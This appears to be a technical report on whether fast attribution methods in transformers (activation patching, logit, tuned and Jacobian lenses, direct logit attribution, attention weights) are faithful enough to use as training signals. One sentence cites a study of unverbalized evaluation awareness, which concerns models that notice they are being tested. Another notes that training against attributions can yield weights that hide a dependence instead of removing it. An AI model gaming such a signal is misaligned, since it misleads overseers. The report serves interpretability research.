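# Cheap attribution methods and whether they stay faithful enough to train against

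## What an attribution claims and how interventions test it

An attribution method scores how much each part of a neural network's input, or each internal part of the network, contributed to one output. Suppose a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". An attribution might put most of the score on the word "Colosseum", or on a few of the model's many internal parts. Researchers use these scores to debug models, to trace how a model performs a task, and sometimes as a training signal.

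Fast attribution methods produce all their scores from one or two passes through the network. Causal methods change each part in turn and measure what happens to the output, which takes far longer but comes closer to what people mean by "contributed". Causal measurements are therefore the usual standard for checking the fast scores. This check matters more when a model is trained against the scores, because lowering a score achieves nothing if the output never depended on what the score measured.

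### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first is a set of attention heads. At each token position, a head computes a weighted mix of information from that position and earlier ones. The second is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately and whose internal units are called neurons.

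Neither half overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to a running total at that position, the residual stream. In the notation of Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, layer $i$ turns the stream $x_i$ into

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i(x_i) + \mathrm{MLP}_i(x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i(x_i)).$$

The final vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the heads and MLPs have added. A normalization step rescales this sum to a standard size, and a last matrix, the unembedding, converts it into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers often track the difference between two logits, such as "Rome" minus "Paris".

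An activation is the value that some part of the network takes on a particular input, and a component is any part that a researcher can score or replace, such as a head, a neuron, or a layer's output. A forward pass runs the model from tokens to logits, and a backward pass works back from the output to compute gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to an activation is the local slope, the rate at which the logit would change if the activation moved very slightly. Most low-compute attribution methods are efficient because one backward pass gives this slope for every activation in the network.

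### Scores, baselines and faithfulness

A contribution is always measured relative to a reference value, called the baseline. For the function $f(x) = 3x$ at $x = 2$, the input contributes 6 to the output relative to a baseline of $x = 0$, and 3 relative to a baseline of $x = 1$. Many attribution methods divide the difference between the actual output and the baseline output among the parts. For an input, the baseline might be zero, an average over the data or a neutral token. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method builds in choices of this kind and that no assumption-free version exists. The choices matter in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical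 orderings.

When attributions disagree, it is a mistake to choose the one that looks most sensible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. A faithful attribution matches what the output actually depends on. The paper's example is an invented system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection to the model's computation.

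Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's computation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject using labels for the correct answer, which bring in beliefs about what the model ought to use. If a loan model relies on the applicant's postcode, a faithful attribution highlights the postcode, even if the model shouldn't use it. They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than the model must lose some information, so a determined critic will find a counterexample to any method. They ask instead how faithful a method is, and on which models, tasks and inputs. Anyone who wants to train against an attribution needs that graded answer.

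### Activation patching

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, divide methods for studying a network's internals into those that observe a computation and those that alter it. A researcher who looks at activations or gradients is observing. In a causal intervention, the researcher alters an input or a component and records how the output changes. Networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well because, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note in *The Hydra Effect*, a researcher knows every parameter, can set any internal value and can repeat the experiment indefinitely, none of which is possible with a human body or an economy.

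The standard intervention is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it with two prompts that differ in one respect:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record an output measure $M$, for instance the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
3. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite one component's activation $a$ with the saved activation $a'$ from the Louvre run. Let every later layer recompute from there.
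4. Record $M$ again. The effect of the component is $M(a') - M(a)$.
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

Suppose $M$ is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt, and patching one head lowers it from 4 to 1. The head's effect is −3, which is three eighths of the distance from 4 to −4. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalize logit differences this way, so that 0 means the patch had no effect on the logit difference and 1 means it moved the logit difference to its value on the other prompt.

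The pair of prompts determines which components the experiment can identify. The Louvre swap picks out components that handle the identity of the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would pick out components that track the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" would pick out those that select which fact to recall. A component that behaves identically on both prompts gets a score of zero, even if the model needs it to produce any answer.

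Copying an activation between runs can also give different answers for the same component depending on the direction of the copy. The clean prompt is the one with the behavior of interest, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the original activation was necessary for the behavior. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behavior.

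### Ablation, and removing inputs

Ablation removes a component's contribution without needing a matched second prompt. The formula $M(a') - M(a)$ stays the same, and only the source of $a'$ changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Resample ablation takes the value from a run on some other text. Resampling is noisy because the result depends on which text is used, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts to get stable figures.

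Researchers can also intervene on the input. In an erasure test, they delete the tokens that an attribution ranks highest and check that the output changes, or delete the lowest-ranked tokens and check that it does not. But a sentence with missing tokens is unlike the training data, so the output may change because the input is unusual rather than because an important token is gone. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), one of the evaluation methods in Sarpong and Commey's survey, is meant to avoid this problem by training a new model only on altered inputs, so that they are no longer unusual to the model. The tester removes the top-ranked features from every example in the dataset, trains the new model on what is left, and compares its loss of accuracy with the loss after removing features at random.

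ROAR requires at least one full training run for each attribution method tested, and its result describes the retrained model rather than the original. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original model relied on only one of them. A faithful attribution ranks that feature first, so ROAR removes it. The retrained model then uses the other feature and loses no accuracy, which makes the faithful attribution look worthless. ROAR therefore tests whether a ranking finds information that the data contain nowhere else, which is related to faithfulness but distinct from it.

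### What the causal answer costs

A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads, so scoring each one by patching takes 1,024 patched forward passes per prompt, besides the two ordinary runs. A gradient method takes one forward and one backward pass. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so patching every head takes more than 300 times as much compute as the gradient method. Patching can skip the layers below the patch, because their activations have not changed, which saves about half of its compute.

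Other choices require even more passes. Averaging over 15 replacement values, as McGrath and colleagues did, brings the count to 15,360 passes per prompt. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, so scoring every neuron across 32 layers takes 352,256 passes. Testing every pair of heads takes 523,776. Zhang and Wang (2026) observe in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that practitioners therefore screen broadly with approximations, chiefly attribution patching, and save real interventions for a short list. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the patching effects at once. A full causal sweep is infeasible for any large model during training, where scores might have to be recomputed for every example at every step.

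### Why the causal reference is imperfect

Patching measures the change in $M$ when $a'$ replaces $a$, which is not necessarily the component's importance.

The measured effect of an intervention depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens with swapping those tokens for similar ones. Earlier work with noise had suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in a concentrated band of MLP layers, with a clear peak around layer 16. When they swapped tokens instead, the peak almost disappeared, and across their settings the peaks with noise were two to five times as high as those with swapped tokens. On another task, they also found different attention heads to be important depending on which method they used.

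That other task, indirect object identification (IOI), recurs throughout this literature. GPT-2 small reads a sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", and the model completes it with "Mary". Wang and colleagues identified the heads responsible, among them three "name movers" that copy the correct name to the output.

The instruction to remove a head is ambiguous because it doesn't specify what value should replace the head's activation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) place the possible replacement values on a line. They take a component's activations on a prompt and on its opposite (such as a true statement and its false twin), call the midpoint $m$ and the difference $\Delta$, and write any replacement as $m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$. The original value is at $\lambda = 1$, the opposite prompt's value is at $\lambda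 = -1$, and the point with no information about the distinction is at $\lambda = 0$. For zero and mean ablation, $\lambda$ depends on the data and differs for each prompt, so a table of ablation scores mixes interventions of different strengths.

Some replacements push the network into states that no real text would produce. Zhang and Nanda found an example in IOI. Wang and colleagues had shown that one head in the first layer helps with the task by detecting the repeated name, but patching with noise wrongly suggested that the head hurts performance. The noise had largely destroyed the head's attention pattern, so the experiment measured the effect of a head that was no longer working properly. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, but they recommend token swaps for this reason.

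#### One part at a time

Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show how patching parts one at a time can mislead. In an AND circuit, the output needs both A and B. Denoising either part alone has no effect because the other is still corrupted, so the experiment misses both. In an OR circuit, either part is enough, so noising misses both: when one is noised, the other still produces the output. The AND circuit is a counterexample to a common reading of patching results, which appears in *PatchLens* (2026), a version of these techniques for non-experts. On that reading, if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information must lie elsewhere.

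Real models contain something like the OR circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small. The logit margin between the right and the wrong name, initially 2.57, changed by only 0.28 because eight known backup heads took over. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Removing heads one at a time hardly reveals the backups. Gong and colleagues scored how well methods rank the eight backups above the other 133 candidate heads, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the intact model, ablating single heads scored 0.603 and the best gradient-based method scored 0.665, so the standard causal reference did slightly worse than its gradient approximation. Their own method, which compares each head's effect before and after the name movers are removed,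 scored 0.941, and a gradient estimate of the same comparison scored 0.938.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out how much single patches can miss in principle. Suppose the output is a cubic polynomial in the outputs of two heads, and the first head feeds the second through a linear connection. The polynomial has ten coefficients, and patching one head at a time can fix only seven independent combinations of them. With five heads in such a chain there are 56 coefficients, and single patches fix 16. The remedy is to patch both heads at once. If $Y(u, v)$ is the output with the heads forced to replacement values $u$ and $v$, and 0 stands for a head's original value, then

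$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

is zero whenever the two effects simply add.

Their measurement of $T$ is more reassuring than the theory. They paired the name movers with the "S-inhibition" heads that feed them in the IOI circuit, and in the median run $T$ was 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect, though single states deviated by far more. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small values. This does not contradict Gong and colleagues, because Kadu and colleagues held the name mover's output fixed, so it could not respond to the upstream change, whereas the backups in the other experiment could. Together, the results suggest that head outputs combine almost additively at the end of the network, and that most of the trouble comes from heads responding to one another.

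#### Self-repair

This response is called self-repair. After a researcher removes a component, later ones change their output to compensate for the loss. McGrath and colleagues found it by comparing two measures of importance that ought to agree. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the final logit through the residual stream, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers recompute. Ablation should do at least as much damage as the direct effect implies, since it can also disrupt later layers. In a 7-billion-parameter model answering 1,209 factual prompts, it usually did less. When the team removed an attention layer in the middle of the network, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, and late MLPs that had been lowering the favored answer's logit lowered it less. Together these changes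 restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model self-repaired even though it was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected as the cause because it switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single heads and on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit after ablation minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. For a single head, the amount varied by token from almost nothing to more than the direct effect that ablation removed, so no fixed factor can correct for it.

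Part of the effect comes from the final normalization. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, so the normalization scales up whatever remains, including the other contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. The problem is worst with zero ablation, which could even raise the logit of the correct token for one head whose only possible source of repair was this rescaling.

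Ahmad and colleagues offer an explanation for the rest. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of the intervention in four models that were judging statements true or false, and measured the contribution of individual later units. Within the natural range of activations, the contribution mostly followed a straight line, $\mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A unit with a negative slope opposes the upstream signal even in the intact model. On this account, "repair" is the loss of that opposition when the signal is ablated, and no backup switches on. The account also fits backups that look dormant. If a unit's own term is 0.5 and its slope is −0.5, its contribution is zero at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.5 once the signal is gone. The 52 to 16 split is weak evidence about networks in general, since the team chose units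 whose weights point at words for truth and falsity. They also attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalization, well below Rushing and Nanda's figure, though the tasks and units differ.

Patrawala and colleagues report opposition on a larger scale in ordinary runs, without ablation. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity near −0.2. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, yet its backup heads are the best-documented case of self-repair, so cancellation between neighboring layers cannot fully explain self-repair.

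When later layers fully compensate for a head's removal, Rushing and Nanda ask whether the head is irrelevant or important but compensated for. Both descriptions are accurate, because the head produced the output in the actual run, and the output would have survived without it. An attribution method can measure either the head's contribution to the actual run or the effect of removing it. A method that measures the contribution will look unfaithful in a test of the effect of removal. This is less of a problem for finding the main parts of a circuit, because a few components matter far more than the rest and usually remain visible after partial compensation. A test of a low-compute method is still clear only if it specifies the replacement value, how many components were replaced together, and whether later layers could respond.

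### Three routes into optimization

So far, this report has covered attribution only as a measurement on a trained network. There are three ways to use that measurement in optimization.

A developer can add the attribution to the training loss, for example by penalizing the score of a feature that the model should ignore. This puts direct pressure on the attribution, because gradients flow through it into the weights it describes. The optimizer can lower the penalty by making the model stop using the feature, or by finding weights that give the feature a low score while the model still depends on it.

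A developer can also compute the attribution separately and use the result to adjust the reward for an answer or the weight of each token in an update. This puts indirect pressure on the attribution, because no gradient passes through it. The model can exploit the attribution's errors only by producing outputs that happen to score well.

An optimizer can also search over explanations of a network whose weights stay frozen, choosing, for example, which components to keep in a circuit or how to split a weight matrix into simpler pieces. The network cannot adapt to the score, but the search can still select an explanation that scores well under a flawed attribution and misdescribes the network.

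## The logit lens and direct logit attribution

The attribution methods that need the least compute use no gradients. They reuse vectors from an ordinary forward pass, and they work because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. The logit lens converts the stream at an intermediate layer into token predictions, which shows where in the network an answer becomes visible. Direct logit attribution divides the final logit among the components that wrote to the stream, which shows where the answer came from. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also draws this distinction.

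### Decoding an intermediate layer

A model ends its forward pass by normalizing the residual stream and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The logit lens performs these two steps early, on the stream $x_i$ that enters layer $i$:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x_i) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x_i)\big).$$

The logit lens comes from a blog post about GPT-2, *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020). In a 48-layer GPT-2, the earliest layers decoded to nonsense or to words of roughly the right kind. Later layers gave better guesses, and the decoded distribution was often close to the final one long before the last layer. After the fragment "GPT-3, an aut", the top guess was "oreceptor" at one stage and only later the correct "oregressive".

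The logit lens isn't guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same function, which would make the decoded words meaningless. He gives two reasons why GPT-2 mostly keeps the same coordinates across layers. Adding to the stream leaves its existing content in place, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favors many small changes over a few large ones.

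Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write out what the logit lens omits. If $F_k(x_k)$ is the vector that layer $k$ adds, the model's actual output is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(x_i + \textstyle\sum_{k \ge i} F_k(x_k)\big)\Big),$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero. This amounts to zero-ablating all the remaining layers at once, with the usual problem that zero is an arbitrary baseline. If the later layers add roughly the same vector on every input, the model can rely on that vector as a constant, and the lens leaves it out.

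The lens also gives wrong readings when layer $i$ stores information in different coordinates from the last layer. Suppose the unembedding takes the logit of "Rome" from the first coordinate and the logit of "Paris" from the second. Layer 10 stores "Rome" as (0, 1), and later layers move it to (1, 0) by adding (1, −1). The logit lens at layer 10 gives "Paris" a logit of 1 and "Rome" a logit of 0, although the model's final answer is "Rome".

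Both problems are common in practice. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. They also found that for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average probabilities the lens gave to vocabulary items differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The same measure between the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits.

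### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_i(x_i) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_i x_i + b_i).$$

The vector $b_i$ represents the average of the missing updates, and the matrix $A_i$ translates layer $i$'s coordinates into those of the last layer. In the example above, $A_{10}$ would swap the two coordinates. Training adjusts only $A_i$ and $b_i$ to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final one. Because the target is the model's output rather than the correct next token, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks. A full set of lenses takes under an hour to train on one server with eight GPUs.

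In every model family Belrose and colleagues tested, the tuned lens agrees with the model's final prediction much better than the logit lens does. But a lens could match the output while relying on different information than the model does, so they also ran causal tests. They searched for the directions in the residual stream whose removal changed the lens's output most, and removed the same directions from the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from other text, and compared how the outputs of the lens and the model changed. The changes matched somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, and better in late layers than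 in early ones.

These tests start from directions that matter to the lens, so they can't detect information that the model uses and the lens ignores. There was some sign of such information, since even the directions with the least influence on the lens had a measurable effect on the model.

Training these corrections takes a lot of compute in large models, because each $A_i$ has as many entries as the square of the stream's width. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) restrict $A_i$ to the identity plus a low-rank matrix, which has far fewer parameters. They trained 482 such lenses for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, covering attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream.

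### The J-lens

Training a lens to match the final output can lead it to skip the intermediate steps. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question that the model answers by going from "Mars" to "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from about 38% of the way through the network, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. In the earliest third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant $b_i$, which does not depend on the input. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) raises the same objection to using a tuned lens to look for hidden intermediate values.

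Gurnee and colleagues propose the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which replaces the trained correction with a measured one. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Here it gives the rate at which each coordinate of the final residual stream changes when a coordinate of $x_i$ moves slightly. They average it over 1,000 prompts, over source positions $t$, and over the same and all later positions $t'$:

$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial x_{i,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(x_i) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_i x_i)\big).$$

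Setting $J_i$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the J-lens ranks the words that an activation tends to make the model produce at some point, not only as the next token. Computing $J_i$ takes a lot of compute, with one backward pass per coordinate of the stream for each prompt, but it has to be done only once per model. Ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses on the tests below.

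Those tests used six sets of prompts on which the model has to work out a known intermediate concept that is neither stated in the prompt nor the answer itself. The J-lens ranked the concept highest on all six, though only slightly above the logit lens on two of them, and the tuned lens came last. On multi-step questions, removing the concept's J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing its logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Swapping one concept for another along J-lens directions also changed the answer more often, in Claude models of three sizes. But the tuned lens best matched the model's next-token prediction at every depth, and the J-lens matched it less well than even the logit lens through most of the network. So how well a lens predicts the output is a poor guide to whether it finds the directions the model computes with.

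Evaluations by others are mixed. A LessWrong post by a self-described beginner, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, found that the logit lens ranked GPT-2 small's own next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst on this measure. The post also found the J-lens worse at predicting tokens one to five positions ahead, at the one layer tested. This result is harder to explain away, because the J-lens's definition ought to favor it on that task. However, GPT-2 is a small model on which the logit lens works unusually well.

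*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used J-lens readings from just before a model's response to predict whether the response would contain a particular marker. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Anthropic's version of the readout had a median score of 0.531 across four benchmarks, and a version with a longer word list reached 0.717. The result depended heavily on which words the researchers looked for.

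### Readable words that the model does not use

None of these lenses can show by itself that the model uses a word at the point where the lens reads it. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tested this in the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B with prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city's token, the state was among the top five words from layer 7 (median) with the J-lens and from layer 22 with the logit lens. They then edited the stream at that token, removing the part along the "Texas" direction and adding a larger amount along the "California" direction. In 40 such swaps between U.S. states, the model gave the new state's capital 92% of the time with J-lens directions and 38% of the time with logit-lens directions. Copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other city also worked 92% of the time.

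"Texas" also becomes readable at the last token, from layer 23, shortly before "Austin" does. The same swap there produced the new capital in at most 8% of pairs. On the Dallas prompt, it made the model answer "California", so the edit reached the output, but no later step turned the state into its capital. The lens shows the same word in both places, although the model computes the capital from only one of them. A training loss on lens readings would therefore penalize both copies alike.

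The lenses can also miss information that is present. On antonym and translation prompts, swaps along either lens's directions worked at most 7% of the time, while copying the word's whole activation from another prompt worked 80 to 88% of the time. At layer 4, the J-lens ranked the word only about 200th at its own token. Words with many dictionary senses did worst, and Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which keeps only what a word does consistently across contexts. A variant in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately in each, which might recover some of what a single average loses.

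Pettyjohn and colleagues applied lenses to many kinds of component and likewise found that the components where a behavior is easiest to read can differ from those where it is easiest to change. Researchers can use a lens reading to choose where to intervene, but they still need the intervention to confirm the reading.

### Splitting the logit among components

Direct logit attribution scores components instead of layers. Let $c_j$ be the vector that component $j$ adds to the stream at the last token, and let $c_0$ be that token's original vector. The final normalization divides the stream by its size $\rho$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g$. (Some models also subtract the average coordinate, which doesn't affect the argument.) If $u$ is the row of $W_U$ for the token of interest, its logit is

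$$z = \frac{u \cdot \big(g \odot \sum_j c_j\big)}{\rho} = \sum_j \frac{u \cdot (g \odot c_j)}{\rho},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The size $\rho$ depends on all the components together, but if it stays at its value from the actual run, every component has a term of its own. That term is the component's score. It is the "direct effect" that McGrath and colleagues compared with ablation, and the scores add up exactly to the logit. For a difference between two logits, $u$ becomes the difference between the two rows.

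The method is closely related to the logit lens. With $\rho$ fixed, a layer's score equals the change in the decoded logit from just before the layer to just after it. The logit lens recomputes the normalization at each layer, so its readings match the summed scores only roughly.

The scores can be positive or negative, and most of them cancel. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) scored individual neurons and attention channels in 18 models and found that the terms pushing against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net total. Accounting for one prediction therefore takes thousands of components when they are ranked by the absolute size of their scores, but dozens when they are measured against the net total. In a 12-layer model that Oskin trained, 53 components accounted for 90% of the net total.

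That figure alone is weak evidence, because a few positive terms can add up to 90% of a small net total while thousands of larger terms cancel out. Oskin's ablations are stronger evidence. With only eight components kept at the last position, and every other neuron and attention channel there zeroed, the model still produced the same token. It never did so with eight random components in 115 predictions. However, the ablations left the earlier positions intact, so the eight components were enough to finish the prediction but not to carry out the whole computation.

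### When a later component erases an earlier one

Direct logit attribution does not account for how removing one component changes the outputs of others. Suppose component A adds 3 to a logit and component B adds 1. A later component, E, takes A's output as input and cancels five sixths of it, adding −2.5. The logit is 3 + 1 − 2.5 = 1.5. If A is removed, E has nothing to cancel, so only B's 1 remains. The logit falls by 0.5, although direct logit attribution credits A with 3.

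| Component | Direct logit attribution | Fall in the logit when removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| E | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Sum | 1.5 | −1 |

A ranks well above B by attribution but below B by removal. The attribution's arithmetic is correct, since A wrote 3 and the scores add up to the logit. The attribution is wrong only as a prediction of what happens when A is removed.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. The team used the ratio $a \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert^2$ to track how much of a head's output $b$ remained in the residual stream $a$ at later layers. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention heads ran, and then fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction, together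 erasing a median of 90.7% of the first-layer head's output. When the team hid that output from the six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the erasure was a response to that output.

Direct logit attribution gave the first head and the erasing heads large, opposite scores. The correlation was −0.70 across 30 text samples, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution on average. Janiak and colleagues built prompts on which the first head's score was misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and by this measure, the head favors "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, 300 times, its score barely changed. The same test sharply changed the scores of other highly ranked heads.

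The head apparently pushes toward "bottom" whatever the text is about. This counts as a contribution when measured against a baseline of zero, but is almost nothing compared with the head's output on other text. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging scores over prompts with different correct answers, so that constant pushes cancel out, and checking the results with activation patching. They studied only one head in one small model. The self-repair found in larger models suggests that later components often respond to earlier ones, though not always by erasing their output.

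### Indirect effects and normalization

Direct logit attribution leaves out any effect a component has on the output by changing what later layers compute, and erasure is one case of this. A head whose only role is to determine which name a later head copies can score close to zero even if the answer depends on it, because the method attributes the whole effect to the later head.

Slopes computed through the later layers can include these effects. In the example, E writes −5/6 of whatever A writes, so each unit from A changes the logit by 1 − 5/6 = 1/6. A's 3 units therefore contribute 0.5, which matches the effect of removing A. The match is exact only because E responds linearly to A. The Jacobian in the J-lens includes responses like E's, but only as an average over many prompts, so it can miss one that occurs in a particular context. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) similarly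 extends the logit lens by adding a feature's effects through later modules to its direct effect on the output.

The fixed normalization causes a separate error. Suppose the components' contributions before normalization add up to 6 and $\rho$ is 4, so the logit is 1.5. A component that supplies 1 of the 6 gets a score of 0.25. Most of its output may point in directions that contribute nothing to this token's logit before normalization but still add to the size of the stream, so removing the component reduces $\rho$ to 3. The logit then rises to 5/3, or about 1.67, even though the component had a positive score and no later layer changed its output.

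## Attention weights as attributions

Attention weights are the cheapest attribution of all, because the forward pass has already computed them. A head at position $i$ compares a query vector $q_i$ from that position with a key vector $k_j$ from each position $j$ up to $i$. The softmax turns these comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values $v_j$:

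$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key, and $v_j$ has already been multiplied by the head's output matrix, so $o_i$ is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream.

This method uses the attention weight itself as the attribution score. If a head at the last word of "The Colosseum is in" puts 0.7 of its weight on "Colosseum", "Colosseum" gets a score of 0.7. A model with 1,024 heads has 1,024 such scores for every pair of positions, so researchers usually average over the heads or pick one layer. These scores take little compute, which is one reason developers have tried using attention weights to assign credit in reinforcement learning.

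### Large weights on small vectors

Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a token whose value vector has length 5. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the head's output. The second contributes a vector of length 0.5, which is more than five times as long, even though its weight is one ninth as large.

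This is common in trained models. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words. BERT's heads put large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, although earlier work had found that changing those weights barely affects the predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's value vectors tend to be shorter when its weights are larger. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separator tokens and −0.06 for ordinary words.

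A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so they can't all be zero, but its output can still be close to zero if the weight falls on short value vectors. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives this from the fact that the output can be no longer than the weighted sum of the value vectors' lengths, $\lVert o_i \rVert \le \sum_j \alpha_{ij} \lVert v_j \rVert$.

In current language models, the first token usually plays this role, and researchers call it an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, and *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found that they were close to zero in one head. The position seems to matter more than the token. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that when the special start token is deleted, a sink forms at the new first position within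 two layers. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks help keep tokens from blurring together in a deep network by limiting how much information the tokens exchange.

A sink can contribute little to the output and still be important. In the example above, zeroing the first token's value vector changes the output by only 0.09, but deleting the token and rescaling the remaining weight to 1 raises the second token's contribution from 0.5 to 5. Both are reasonable ways to remove a token, and they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the large weight mattered.

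### Positions and input tokens

Attention weights also refer to positions, and after the first layer the vector at a position no longer represents a single word. By the middle of the network, the residual stream at "is" may already contain information from "Colosseum". A head at "in" can then get that information from "is" while giving "Colosseum" no weight.

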